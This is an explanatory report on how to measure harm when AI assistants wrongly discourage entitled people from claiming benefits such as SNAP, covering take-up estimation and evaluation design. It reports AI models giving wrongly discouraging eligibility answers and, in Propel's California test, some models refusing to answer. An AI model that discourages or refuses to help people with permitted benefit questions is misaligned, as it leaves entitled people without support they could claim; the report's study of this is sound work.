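# Measuring the harm when AI assistants discourage people from claiming what they are entitled to

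## Why a wrongly discouraged claim leaves no record

Most public benefits go only to people who claim them, as do many tax credits, refunds and compensation payments. People also have to request an appeal against an official decision. Those who are unsure whether to ask have always turned to friends, advisers and helplines, and many now turn to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If the assistant wrongly tells them that they do not qualify, they may never apply, and the office that would have paid them has no way of knowing this.

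An *entitlement* is a payment, service or remedy that a person has a right to under the rules if they claim it. *Take-up* is the share of entitled people who receive a benefit, and *non-take-up* is the share who do not. Non-take-up is much older than AI, but discouragement by an AI assistant is a new cause of it and is hard to count.

### One question about savings

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly the Food Stamp Program, is the main US food benefit. The federal government pays for the benefits and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees them, while states, or in some places counties, decide who qualifies. In an average month of fiscal year 2025, 42.4 million people in 22.6 million households received SNAP, and the benefit averaged about $353 per household, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*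 (2026). Applicants must have a low income, and in some states they must also pass an asset test, which limits their bank balances and similar savings.

Someone who has just lost a job but still has savings might therefore ask, "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" In August and September 2025, Propel, a company that builds tools for navigating benefits, put that question to 44 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, released over a span of about eighteen months. Dave Guarino ran the test and reported it in Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*. He used the same prompt each time and set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely wording and so removes most of the random variation between answers.

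The oldest models did worst. GPT-3.5 replied that $10,000 in savings "may make you ineligible for SNAP" because the program had asset limits. Models of that generation often also suggested calling the local office. By mid-2024, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were mentioning that some states had dropped the asset limit, though vaguely and sometimes with outdated dollar amounts. The best of the 2025 models (GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered that it depended on the state and listed the states that still had a limit. "Most states don't care about your savings," GPT-5 wrote. A few models correctly gave Nebraska's limit as $25,000, so $10,000 in savings is allowed there.

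GPT-3.5's sentence is literally true, since SNAP has asset limits and $10,000 may exceed one. It is harmful because an ordinary reader would conclude that applying is probably a waste of time. By Propel's count, that conclusion was wrong in 37 states and the District of Columbia, which applied no asset limit to most applicants.

A household with $10,000 in assets may well qualify, depending on its state and income, even though the federal asset limit for fiscal year 2027 is $3,000, or $4,750 if a member is elderly or disabled. A state may treat a household as automatically passing the asset test if it receives, or is authorized to receive, any benefit funded by Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the federal block grant for cash welfare. That benefit can be as minor as a brochure about domestic violence, as in Minnesota, or a mention of a pregnancy-prevention hotline on the application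 form, as in Delaware. This option, called *broad-based categorical eligibility*, lets a state drop the asset test altogether and raise the gross income limit to as much as twice the poverty line. The household's income after deductions must still be low enough to produce a payment.

The test covers one question, and Propel, which ran it, has an interest in AI tools for benefits. Propel also used Claude Opus 4.1 to run the test and analyze the answers, then named that model among the best performers. Guarino took responsibility for the conclusions, but an independent marker would have been better. The test used a fixed prompt at temperature 0, which gives a model's most likely answer to one wording, whereas real users phrase things in many ways and get varying replies. No one in the test was actually deciding whether to apply, so Propel could only infer, though reasonably, that a GPT-3.5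 user would have given up. The improvement between generations still looks real, but the test can't show how often models make errors across benefits or how many claims are lost.

### The right answer moves

Propel's answer key was slightly out of date. It listed Alaska among thirteen states with asset limits, which matches the April edition of USDA's chart of state rules, *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2025). But Alaska had already passed a law to remove its limit, as The Alaska Current reported in *Critical food stamp reform becomes law without Dunleavy’s signature* (2024). The state began using broad-based categorical eligibility on July 1, 2025, according to the Alaska Department of Health's *SNAP Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2025), and the August 2025 edition of the USDA chart shows no asset limit there. When Propel ran its test, 38 states plus the District of Columbia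 therefore had no asset limit. Propel marked a model correct if it listed Alaska among the states with limits, even though that answer discouraged Alaskans from claiming.

Alaska's publications would mislead a careful reader too. The Alaska Department of Health's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* web page still gives a $3,000 limit "for most households", beside deduction amounts that match fiscal year 2027. The department's leaflet *SNAP Makes America Stronger* (2025) mentions the broad rule in a note on income but then gives the same $3,000 limit. Some households fall outside the broad rule, for instance after a disqualification for fraud, but the department describes most of its SNAP households as inside it. The statute and the federal chart are better evidence than the web page, but a person or a model relying on that page would get the discouraging answer from an official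 source.

State asset limits had barely changed by June 2026. The USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2026) chart still lists 38 states and the District of Columbia as having no asset limit, and $10,000 is also within Nebraska's limit. Indiana dropped broad-based categorical eligibility in July 2026, and Indiana Public Media's *Indiana families dropped from SNAP as state and federal changes collide* (2026) reported that the state's limit for households without an elderly or disabled member fell from $5,000 to $3,000. Someone there with $10,000 was over the limit both before and after the change.

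On November 10, 2026, USDA proposed a much larger change, which would end the broad rule nationwide. The department estimates that 3.2 million households, or 6.3 million people, would lose automatic eligibility (Hooson, 2026, *New SNAP rule could see 6.3 million people lose benefits*). Comments close on December 10, and nothing changes unless USDA publishes a final rule (Paluzzi, 2026, *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility for SNAP*). USDA proposed a similar change in 2019 but withdrew it two years later. If this one takes effect, the federal asset limit will again apply to most applicants across the country, and GPT-3.5's reply from early 2024 will become roughly right. Any judgement that an answer was wrong therefore has to be tied to a place and a date.

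### From question to payment

An answer contains a *discouragement error* if it says or implies to an entitled person that they do not qualify or should not bother to claim. Whether an answer contains this error depends on who is asking as much as on the text. GPT-3.5's reply would be an error for a low-income household in Ohio, which has no asset limit, but a fair warning for a household in Wyoming, where the federal limit applies.

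An *omission error* is an answer that leaves out an entitlement, deadline, appeal right or question that the person needed. For example, under the ordinary federal rules, SNAP's gross income limit does not apply to a household with an elderly or disabled member. An assistant that tells a retired couple about the limit without asking their ages makes an omission error, even though the limit is a real rule. *False encouragement*, the opposite of a discouragement error, is telling a person who is not entitled that they qualify.

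For any of these errors to change what someone receives, it has to travel along a chain.

| Link | What happens | What the benefit agency records |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A person asks an assistant whether they qualify | Nothing, unless the agency runs the assistant |
| Answer | The assistant replies | Nothing, or at most a chat log |
| Belief | The person decides whether applying is worth the trouble | Nothing |
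| Application | The person files a form | Identity, date, household, stated income and savings |
| Decision | The agency interviews the person, checks proof, and approves or denies | The evidence, the outcome and the reasons, plus any appeal |
| Payment | The agency puts money on a benefit card | Amounts, dates and later corrections |

The number of bad answers doesn't measure the number of lost claims, because a discouraged person may distrust the answer, call the local office as the older models advised, or apply anyway. A claim can also fail later for reasons unrelated to the assistant. SNAP applicants, for example, have to complete an interview and hand over pay stubs, rent receipts and utility bills.

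The records are also split between organizations. The company behind a general-purpose assistant may have a record of the conversation, but it does not normally learn whether the person was entitled or went on to apply. The agency knows who applied, but it does not know what an assistant told them or the people who did not apply.

Government chatbots only partly close this gap. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that some states are introducing them to answer eligibility questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The agency can then keep the log. But someone who types the $10,000 question hasn't given their income or household size, and without those facts the agency can't tell from the log whether a discouraging reply was wrong.

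### What outcome data can and cannot contain

When an agency wrongly denies an application, the form, the decision and the stated reason are evidence of the error, and the applicant knows about the refusal and can contest it. The same is true of wrongful cuts to a benefit someone already receives. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who founded the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that reduced the hours of home care available to thousands of Medicaid recipients. The loss could be shown in court by comparing recipients' hours before and after the algorithm.

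Overpayments also leave records, and officials have strong reasons to check them. Starting in fiscal year 2028, a state may have to fund part of its SNAP benefits, depending on its payment error rate, a federal measure of how accurately it pays. Most states will owe between 5 and 15 percent, according to *Trump Administration Rule Would Take SNAP Away From Millions More Working Families*, a statement from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a policy institute that opposes the cuts. Because the error rate is based on payments, a household that never applied adds nothing to it, and the state spends nothing on benefits for that household.

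People fall into four cases, depending on whether they are entitled and what the assistant told them. The table shows how each case usually ends if the person believes the answer.

| | Told yes | Told no |
|---|---|---|
| **Entitled** | Correct answer. The person applies, and the agency records a decision and a payment. | Discouragement error. The person does not apply, and **the agency records nothing**. |
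| **Not entitled** | False encouragement. The person applies, and the agency records a denial or, if it slips up, an overpayment that an audit may find. | Correct answer. The person does not apply, and the agency records nothing. |

Outcome data omit entitled people who didn't apply because an assistant told them they didn't qualify. The data also omit people who didn't apply because they were correctly told the same thing, so the agency can't tell the two groups apart. An assistant that saves ineligible people a pointless interview can leave the agency with as few applications as one that talks eligible people out of their food benefit.

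An agency's statistics can improve even when an assistant discourages entitled people from applying. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people are thinking of applying for a benefit, that 800 of them are entitled, and that the agency never makes a mistake. If everyone applies, the agency approves 800 and denies 200, an approval rate of 80 percent. Now suppose that all 1,000 ask an assistant first and follow its advice. It correctly discourages 150 of the 200 people who are not entitled, and wrongly discourages 200 of the 800 who are. The agency receives 650 applications and approves 600 of them, or 92 percent. Denials drop from 200 to 50, appeals probably drop too, and staff have about a third fewer applications to process. Every decision the agency makes is still correct, but 200 entitled people go without the benefit.

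The approval rate in this setting rises whenever the assistant discourages a larger share of the people who are not entitled than of the people who are. In the example, those shares are 75 and 25 percent. Shares of 60 and 50 percent would also raise the rate, to 83 percent, even though half of all entitled people would be discouraged from applying. The rate would fall if the assistant discouraged a larger share of the entitled people. The agency cannot calculate from the approval rate how many people were discouraged, because it does not know how many were thinking of applying.

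Complaints can also miss wrongly discouraged claims, because a person who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain about it. Amanda Renteria, chief executive of the nonprofit Code for America, advises states that adopt AI to try it in small counties first and to watch for sharp drops in eligibility. This should help states catch a system that wrongly rejects applicants, but they could still miss a chatbot that turns people away before they apply, because those people never reach an eligibility decision.

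Bad advice lowers the total caseload, but so do tighter rules, rising incomes and missed paperwork, and the total doesn't separate them. The number of people on SNAP in Indiana fell from 588,184 in April 2025 to 508,166 in April 2026, a drop of nearly 14 percent that came before the state's own rule change in July. If an assistant had discouraged a few thousand people from claiming, it would be impossible to tell from a fall of 80,000.

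Counting them takes evidence from outside the agency's files. A measurement needs these quantities, in this order:

1. The number of people who were entitled, and whether the person behind a given question was one of them.
2. The *discouragement rate*, which is the share of answers to entitled people that contain a discouragement error.
3. The share of answers that contain an omission error.
4. The share of people who act on what the assistant tells them.
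5. The number of claims lost, counting only people who would otherwise have applied and received something.
6. The distribution of those losses across groups, such as older people or people with little English.
7. The change in these rates over time in a service that people are using, as models and rules change.
8. The value of what people lost, in money and in whatever else depended on the claim. Children in SNAP households, for instance, qualify automatically for free school meals.

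## Establishing who was entitled

A discouraging answer is an error only if the person who received it was entitled, and in most cases no official has ever decided whether they were. To score the answer, anyone testing an assistant therefore needs a *reference eligibility*, the best available judgement of whether the person was entitled. Researchers can get one by applying coded eligibility rules to survey data, by adding official records to that data, or by asking an expert to judge the individual case.

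The choice of method depends on the purpose. Counting how many people in a country are entitled to a benefit but don't receive it requires a survey and a computer model, ideally with official records as well. Deciding whether the person who typed the $10,000 question was entitled, in their state and in that month, usually requires someone who knows the rules and has access to the facts of that person's case.

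### Running the rules over a survey

*Microsimulation* means applying coded benefit rules to household data to calculate who is entitled and to how much. The analyst starts with a survey that records each household's members, earnings, rent, savings and benefits received. A program then applies that year's rules to each household and calculates how much benefit it is entitled to. Households entitled to more than zero count as eligible, and the take-up rate is the share of them that report receiving the benefit.

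Popova, Vella and colleagues (2026), in *Unclaimed Support*, did this for the UK from 2008 to 2023, except 2010 and 2011, for which they had no data. They used the Family Resources Survey, a yearly survey of household incomes, and UKMOD, a free tax-benefit model that the University of Essex maintains. They covered Child Benefit, which goes to families with children; Pension Credit, which tops up low pensions; and Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age. Universal Credit has been replacing six older "legacy" benefits since 2013. The survey can't show whether a household would fall under the new system or the old one, so the estimate combines the two.

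| Benefit | Take-up as charted | Take-up in the tables behind the trend analysis, 2008 and 2023 | Latest official figure the study cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child Benefit | Close to 90% until 2013, about 80% by 2023 | 94.6% and 79.4% | 88% |
| Universal Credit and legacy benefits | 65–70% until 2015, about 60% by 2023 | 58.4% and 53.5% | None for Universal Credit |
| Pension Credit | 40–50% throughout | 40.8% and 33.9% | About 65% |

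All three rates fell, but their levels are much less certain. The study's charts and tables differ by several points, and for Pension Credit the official figure is far higher than both. Popova and colleagues attribute that gap to pensioners not reporting the benefit or their savings, and to assumptions in the model.

The survey also includes too few recipients, with about 27 percent fewer people on Pension Credit than official records show and about 30 percent fewer on Universal Credit. The missing recipients are absent from both the numerator and the denominator of the take-up rate, which cancels only part of the bias. If true take-up were 65 percent and the survey missed 27 percent of recipients but nobody else, it would represent 475 recipients and 350 non-recipients out of every 1,000 eligible pensioners, and take-up would appear to be 58 percent. This accounts for some of the Pension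 Credit gap but not most of it. The official figure is the safer estimate of the level of take-up because the government's method uses actual caseloads.

With a free model and a public survey, the main expense is the analyst's time, spent fitting the survey to the model and keeping the rules current. That expense rises sharply when no existing survey includes the right questions. Belgian researchers ran their own survey to measure non-take-up, and *Generating the TAKEMOD input dataset* (Bolland, 2022) is a full technical report on cleaning and merging the data and filling the gaps. The finished file had 4,986 observations, of which only 2,769 were people who had answered the survey.

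### People who don't report their benefits

Surveys count a household as a non-claimant if it receives a benefit but doesn't report it. Some people forget, confuse one benefit with another, or are embarrassed. Meyer, Mittag and Goerge (2020) checked survey answers about food stamps against official records in two US states. Of the households that received food stamps, 23 percent did not report them in the Survey of Income and Program Participation, 35 percent in the American Community Survey, the largest US household survey, and 50 percent in the Current Population Survey, the source of official poverty statistics.

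*Race, Ethnicity, and Measurement Error* (Meyer, Mittag and Wu, 2024) reviewed eighteen studies that linked US surveys to official records, and found that benefits usually go unreported more often among Black, Hispanic and Asian recipients than among white ones. For Social Security, the surveys missed 6.4 percent of white recipients, 13.6 percent of Black recipients, 14.3 percent of Hispanic recipients and 15.5 percent of Asian recipients. For unemployment insurance, the Current Population Survey missed about a third of white recipients and about half of Black and Hispanic ones. Differences in income, family and education explain some of this, but large gaps remain after adjusting for them.

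The gap varies by program and period. For SNAP in the Survey of Income and Program Participation, Black recipients were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white recipients to go unrecorded in 2010–2013, but only half a point more likely in 2014–2020. Nobody has established the cause, but distrust of government, the choice of interviewers and survey design are all possible.

Underreporting can make an assistant appear to deter one group more than another. If Black recipients are less likely than white recipients to report a benefit, a survey will exaggerate non-take-up among Black households, and an analyst could blame the assistant for a gap caused by misreporting. Meyer and colleagues found that survey answers tended to show minorities as no more likely than white people to receive unemployment insurance. When they used official records instead and held other characteristics constant,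 Black people were 2.8 percentage points more likely than white people to receive it in one survey and 1.7 points more likely in another.

### Adding official records

Linking means matching each survey respondent to their entry in government files, using a shared identifier or their name, address and date of birth. The analyst then replaces what the respondent said about benefits with what the agency paid. Ideally, the files also supply earnings for the same month as the rest of the survey data.

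Ireland's Working Family Payment shows how much this can change. It goes to low-paid employees who have children and work at least 38 hours a fortnight. It pays 60 percent of the gap between the family's weekly income and a limit. In 2022 the limit for a family with one child was €551, so such a family with €451 a week would get €60. *The trouble with take-up* (Doorley and Kakoulidou, 2023) estimated take-up for 2019 using two models that run on the same software but use different versions of Ireland's household income survey.

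| | Survey linked to official records | Survey with self-reported receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Households receiving | 52,733 | 11,707 |
| Households eligible | 100,365 | 80,085 |
| Take-up | 53% | 15% |
| Unclaimed in the year | €129 million | €324 million |

Official statistics show 53,104 recipient households, so the survey with self-reports missed nearly four in five of them. That survey also mismatches years, combining this year's working hours and children with last year's income. Applying the previous year's rules instead lowered estimated take-up to 13 percent. Doorley and Kakoulidou consider the linked estimate much more accurate. Its match with official numbers supports this, although they had reweighted the linked survey to improve that match. Without the reweighting, estimated take-up is 47 percent. Both samples are also small, with 100 recipient households in the linked data and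 27 in the self-reported data.

Muñoz-Higueras, Köppe and colleagues (2024) later studied the same benefit in *Non-take-up of in-work benefits*. They used the European version of the survey for 2014 to 2019 and estimated non-take-up at 63 to 76 percent. Anyone estimating the harm from an assistant in Ireland could therefore start by assuming that about half, two thirds or 85 percent of eligible people do not claim.

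Checking survey answers against payment records makes less difference in Germany, where people report their benefits more accurately. *Non-Take-Up of Unemployment Benefit II in Germany* (Wiemers, 2025) covers the country's basic minimum income, since renamed Citizen's Income, from 2008 to 2020. The survey answers put the share of eligible households that did not receive it at 36.1 percent, and correcting them with the Federal Employment Agency's payment records lowered this to 32.7 percent.

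The records in that study corrected only the data on who received the benefit. Wiemers still had to estimate who was eligible by running survey answers through an open-source model called GETTSIM, and some inputs were guesses. The survey asked for rent including heating, so he assumed heating made up 19 percent of it. It recorded savings only in bands, so he gave each household the average for its band. He also raised the model's cap on rent from €10 to €15 per square metre, because the results then fitted reported benefits better.

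Wiemers excluded pensioners, students, recent refugees, households containing more than one family unit, and couples where one partner had not been interviewed, so 32.7 percent is not meant as a rate for the whole of Germany. The corrected rate rose from 29.3 percent in 2008 to 39.2 percent in 2020, but he attributes most of the rise to the sample. Part of the sample came from lists of people who had received the benefit at some time, and the later lists included more people who had already stopped receiving it.

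Getting permission to link records is harder than the computing. Linking requires a legal basis and usually an agreement with the agency and secure data storage. In Germany, each respondent must also consent. Refusals and failed matches removed only 6 percent of Wiemers's eligible observations. An outside group testing a chatbot is unlikely to get such access on its own, but it can use researchers' published rates.

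### Households the model puts on the wrong side

Even with perfect records of who was paid, a model can misclassify households' eligibility. If it counts ineligible households as eligible, most of them will appear to be failing to claim, and non-take-up will look too high. The estimate also omits any eligible households that are not claiming if the model wrongly classifies them as ineligible.

The one visible sign of trouble is the *beta error*, in which a household receives a benefit although the model finds it ineligible. The beta error rate, the share of all recipients in that position, was 6.3 percent in Wiemers's corrected data. Such a household may have reported its income incorrectly, the agency may have paid it by mistake, or the model may be wrong.

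Bruckmeier (2026), in *Evaluating the results of a social benefit simulation using individual administrative data*, isolated the share of error that comes from the simulation model itself. He ran the GETTSIM model on German job-centre files covering 1.43 million monthly observations of people who were receiving Unemployment Benefit II. The files contained the incomes and rents that officials had used to set the payments, so survey mistakes could not explain any errors. The model still classified 9.3 percent of the observations as ineligible. In 96 percent of those, it had assigned the household to Housing Benefit instead, with or without an extra child benefit. German law doesn't let a household draw these together with Unemployment Benefit II, and the model was applying the boundary between them incorrectly. Removing the rent cap and tightening the boundary rule reduced the error rate to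 2.9 percent.

Bruckmeier concludes that when the data are good, leaving beta-error households out of the calculation overstates non-take-up, because many of them really are eligible. Including them understates it when the data are poor, since many are then people who misreported receiving the benefit. No amount of coding will remove every error, because local offices have discretion, for instance over whether to cover an unusually high rent.

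Studies divide the number of these misfits by different totals, so their error rates can't be compared directly. Popova and colleagues divide by the number of eligible people and get 3 to 6 percent for Universal Credit and the legacy benefits. *Hits and misses*, Chapple and Hyslop's New Zealand study, divides by the number of ineligible people and reports that 1.3 percent of them received Jobseeker Support in 2016. It also found that only 7.3 percent of working-age people were eligible and that about 40 percent of those did not receive it, so roughly one recipient in five was someone the method had classed as ineligible. The same arithmetic gives nearly half for Supported Living Payment, which mainly serves people with serious illness or disability. The study used a labour force survey, which is probably a poor guide to who meets a medical test.

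A low beta error rate alone does not show that a model is good, because one that classified everyone as eligible would have a beta error rate of zero and a greatly inflated non-take-up rate. The two rates have to be read together. It also helps to publish a range, as Harnisch (2019) did in *Non-Take-Up of Means-Tested Social Benefits in Germany* by reporting upper and lower bounds under different assumptions.

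An invented example shows how much such errors can change a result. Suppose a model finds 1,000 households eligible and 650 of them report receiving the benefit, so non-take-up is 35 percent. If 100 of the 350 non-claimants have savings the survey missed and are actually ineligible, removing them from both counts lowers non-take-up to 250 out of 900, or 28 percent. The table continues the example through the other errors, one at a time.

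| Correction | Eligible | Not receiving | Non-take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 350 | 35% |
| Remove 100 non-recipients who are in truth ineligible | 900 | 250 | 28% |
| Reclassify 40 who receive the benefit but did not report it | 900 | 210 | 23% |
| Add 50 eligible recipients whom the model had excluded | 950 | 210 | 22% |
| Add 60 eligible non-recipients whom the model had excluded | 1,010 | 270 | 27% |

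Payment records would reveal the 40 who did not report the benefit, and the beta error rate would point to the 50 excluded recipients, but finding the 100 with hidden savings and the 60 excluded non-claimants would take better information about the households. The 60 matter most for this subject because they are entitled but unpaid, and the reference wrongly classifies them as ineligible. If an assistant told them not to claim, a test using this model would mark its answer correct.

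### Judging a single case

A national model can't determine whether the person in a single conversation was entitled, because that person has rarely given the facts the rules depend on. A benefits adviser can ask for them. A sound procedure is to collect the person's full circumstances, specify the place and date, and have two advisers decide separately, each writing down the rule they applied and any missing fact that would change the result. A third adviser settles disagreements. Advisers must be allowed to answer "Cannot tell from these facts", since otherwise they will guess and the assistant will be scored against their guesses.

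The data come from the person, with documents if possible, or from a case that the tester has written out completely. Written cases are easier, but they leave out real-life complications such as irregular pay or a partner who is there half the week. Bruckmeier's results suggest taking the most care with households with children and people who had come to Germany from crisis countries, because the model's errors were larger for these groups. He also suggests treating overlapping benefits together, so that a household counts as missing out only if it qualifies for at least one of them and claims none. This suits the testing of assistants too, since correctly telling someone that they don't qualify for one benefit is little use if they qualify for an overlapping one.

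This method takes a lot of expert time at scale. If each adviser spent twenty minutes on a case, which is only an assumption, judging 1,000 cases twice would take about 670 hours, not counting time spent resolving disputes. Running another 1,000 households through an existing model takes almost no extra work. A sensible compromise is to use coded rules for plain cases, which can also serve to test models, and have advisers judge the borderline cases and a random sample of the rest.

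Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two advisers who both relied on Alaska's outdated web page, for example, would agree on the wrong savings limit, so advisers need to work from the rules themselves. When people do apply, the agency's decision is a useful check, but it can also be wrong, and there is no decision to check for people who were discouraged from applying.

### What a national rate can say about an assistant

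An assistant could wrongly turn away at most the number of people entitled to a benefit, and so far it could have turned away at most the number of them not receiving it. In the linked Irish data, about 100,000 households were entitled and about 48,000 of them were not receiving the benefit. The non-take-up rate does not show why those households went without.

A fall in the take-up rate doesn't show what caused it either. Popova and colleagues tried to explain the UK decline by separating changes in who was eligible from changes in how likely similar people were to claim. Take-up of Universal Credit and the benefits it replaced fell by 5 percentage points between 2008 and 2023. Changes in the eligible population alone would have raised it by about 5 points. Similar people also became less likely to claim, which alone would have lowered it by about 17 points, and the interaction of the two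 changes raised it by 6 to 7. The 17-point effect could reflect the new system's design, stricter conditions, public attitudes or anything else that changed over the period, and the study can't separate these causes. Take-up had already fallen below its 2008 level by about 2018, years before ChatGPT was released.

An assistant's effect would probably be too small to see in take-up estimates anyway. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tenth of entitled people ask an assistant about a benefit in a given year, that 5 percent of them get a wrongly discouraging answer, and that half of those give up a claim they would have made. Take-up would fall by a quarter of a percentage point. The 2023 estimate for Pension Credit has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and the one for Universal Credit and the legacy benefits about 2.4. Yet among a million entitled people, that fall would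 mean 2,500 lost claims. The same assistant may also be telling other people about benefits they had never heard of, which would raise take-up.

### Choosing not to claim

Some of the people in these figures know they qualify and would rather not claim. In 2013, for example, the UK introduced a tax charge that takes Child Benefit back from higher earners, and take-up in the top quarter of incomes fell by more than 10 percentage points that year. Many of those parents presumably decided not to claim money they would have to repay. In Ireland, 53 percent of eligible households took up the Working Family Payment, but they received 73 percent of the money available, so those who missed out were mostly entitled to smaller sums. They may have decided that a small payment wasn't worth the forms, or they may never have looked into it because they had little at stake.

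The usual economic model of claiming doesn't help to separate these groups. It assumes that people claim when the benefit outweighs the trouble and stigma for them, and it treats not knowing the rules as another burden. Someone who knowingly chose not to claim looks the same in the data as someone who wrongly believed there was nothing to claim.

*Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) tries to separate people who decide against a benefit from people who never consider it. It studies WIC, the US food program for pregnant women, new mothers and young children. About 96 percent of eligible households in the program one month were still in it the next, or 94 percent if they had to prove their eligibility again. Only 4 percent of eligible households outside the program joined the next month. The study therefore models claiming in two stages, in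 which households outside the program must notice it before they can choose whether to join. Entry would also be low if most of these households had already considered WIC and turned it down, so separating the two groups depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data.

A person discouraged by an assistant fits neither stage well. They noticed the benefit and asked about it, and their decision not to apply looks like an active choice, but it was based on false information. The direct way to find such people is to interview entitled non-claimants and ask, before telling them anything, whether they think they qualify and where they got that idea. Anyone who knew they qualified and declined is not a victim of a wrong answer. Those who thought they didn't qualify were misinformed, perhaps by an assistant, a neighbour or an out-of-date web page. Some of them would not have claimed even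 with the right answer, and finding out how many requires an experiment.

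## Testing how often an assistant wrongly says no

Testers start from questions that people really ask and write cases on both sides of each eligibility threshold. They put every case to the assistant and record whether the answer encourages or discourages a claim. Because they know who is entitled in each case, they can sort wrong answers into discouragement errors, where the assistant discourages someone who is entitled, and false encouragement, where it encourages someone who is not. Published tests tend to skip this sorting and give one overall score, which can be the same for two assistants that discourage very different numbers of entitled people.

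### Two error rates behind one score

Let *D* be the discouragement rate, and let *F*, the *false encouragement rate*, be the share of answers to people who are not entitled that tell them they qualify. If *p* is the entitled share of the cases, and every answer amounts to a yes or a no, then:

accuracy = 1 − [*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

The bracket adds the two kinds of mistake, each as a share of all cases. For example, if a test has 1,000 cases and the person is entitled in 600 of them, *p* is 0.6.

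| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | 5% | 15% |
| Entitled people wrongly put off | 30 of 600 | 90 of 600 |
| *F* | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| People wrongly told they qualify | 70 of 400 | 10 of 400 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Both assistants get 900 cases right, but B wrongly puts off three times as many people as A.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If only 200 of the 1,000 people were entitled, the same error rates would give B an accuracy of 95 percent and A only 85 percent. An assistant that told everyone no would be 80 percent accurate on that set, despite turning away all 200 entitled people. Testers therefore need to publish *D* and *F* separately, along with the number of cases used to calculate each.

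Prompting a model to wrongly reject fewer eligible people can make it wrongly accept more ineligible ones. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested whether models could judge applicants' eligibility in 68 cases under an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews, in which some exceptions cancel others. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 right, and all seven errors were wrongful rejections. A prompt written to make the model consider each exemption separately cut wrongful rejections to four but added 20 wrongful acceptances, so accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent. The paper comes from Aethis, a company that makes a competing product, and the cases were deliberately hard, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions.

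### Writing and running the cases

In Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, Guarino recommends that someone who knows the program well start by asking many models many questions, without writing any code, and note what is subtly wrong with the answers. He tells testers to look for harms such as telling an eligible person that they are ineligible. He takes some scenarios from problems that SNAP recipients describe on Reddit. Helpline records would also be a good source, because they include people who never post online.

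Each case needs an opening question in the person's own words, plus a sheet of facts about the place, date, household, income and savings that the person can supply if the assistant asks.

The cases should then cross each threshold in small steps. Indiana, for example, now applies the federal SNAP asset limit of $3,000, or $4,750 if a member of the household is elderly or disabled. Four invented households that meet every other condition could test it:

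| Savings | Oldest member | Passes the asset test? |
|---|---|---|
| $2,900 | 45 | Yes |
| $3,000 | 45 | Yes, because the limit is a maximum |
| $3,100 | 45 | No |
| $3,100 | 67 | Yes, under the higher limit |

An assistant that knows the main limit but not the exception will get the first three right and wrongly turn away the fourth.

Testing cases exactly on a threshold can reveal errors that don't show up in cases further away. Simpson and colleagues also tested an insurance policy with a rule that restored cover for projects worth £500 million or more. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 wrongly denied a claim on a project worth exactly £500 million but accepted the same claim on one worth £800 million.

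A test also needs cases on both sides of each eligibility threshold, because an assistant that leans towards no will look well informed whenever no is the right answer. Propel asked several models about a hypothetical unemployed person with $10,000 in the bank, first in Texas, where the savings rule them out, and then in California, where most applicants face no asset limit. The models could reply only YES, NO or REFUSE. GPT-4o Mini and o3 Mini correctly said no for Texas, so a test with only that case would have given them full marks. On the California case, all of OpenAI's models either answered wrongly or refused, while all of Anthropic's and Google's answered correctly.

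Some errors predictably make an assistant say no too often. When Propel asked models for SNAP's income limit in February 2025, most gave the previous fiscal year's figure. The limits change each October with the cost of living and normally rise, so an old figure is usually too low. Using it wrongly excludes anyone whose income falls between the old limit and the new one, so a good test includes people in that gap.

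A test full of borderline cases will overstate the error rate among real users. Suppose *D* is 20 percent for borderline cases and 2 percent for plain ones. A test set split equally between the two would give 11 percent. If only a tenth of the entitled people who ask have borderline cases, the rate among all entitled people who ask is 3.8 percent. Testers can correct for this by weighting each type of case by how often it comes up in real questions, if they have a sample of those questions.

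Testers should also use the same product as the people they are concerned about, because a free app, a paid app and the same company's model without web search can all give different answers. They should record the model and settings, as well as the date, because companies can change a model without changing its name. When Simpson and colleagues repeated the spacecraft test in April 2026 with the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 61 correct answers to 67, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 62 to 60.

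### Scoring "you may be ineligible"

Many answers are neither a plain yes nor a plain no. For example, GPT-3.5's reply to Propel's $10,000 question was literally true but discouraging. It makes sense to score a hedged answer by what an ordinary reader would take from it, because that reader decides whether to apply.

One way to test how people will understand an answer is to show it, along with the question, to several people who don't know the rules, without telling them whether the person in the case is entitled. They say whether that person, after reading the answer, would expect to qualify, expect not to qualify, or have no idea. Experts are needed to determine whether the person is entitled, but they are unsuitable for this step because they will notice the word "may" and fill in the exceptions from memory.

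The replies below are invented, and the person asking is entitled.

| Reply | What a lay reader would probably conclude | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "You may be ineligible, because the program has an asset limit." | Probably no | Discouragement error |
| "A few states might turn you down, but most have no asset limit, so it's worth applying." | Probably yes | Correct |
| "That depends on where you live. Which state are you in?" | Nothing yet | Supply the state and score the next reply |
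| "I can't determine eligibility. Please contact your local office." | Nothing either way | Count separately as no answer |

Readers will disagree about some answers, and publishing a range is better than forcing a decision. If 30 of 600 answers to entitled people were clearly discouraging and readers could not agree on another 45, *D* would lie between 5 and 12.5 percent.

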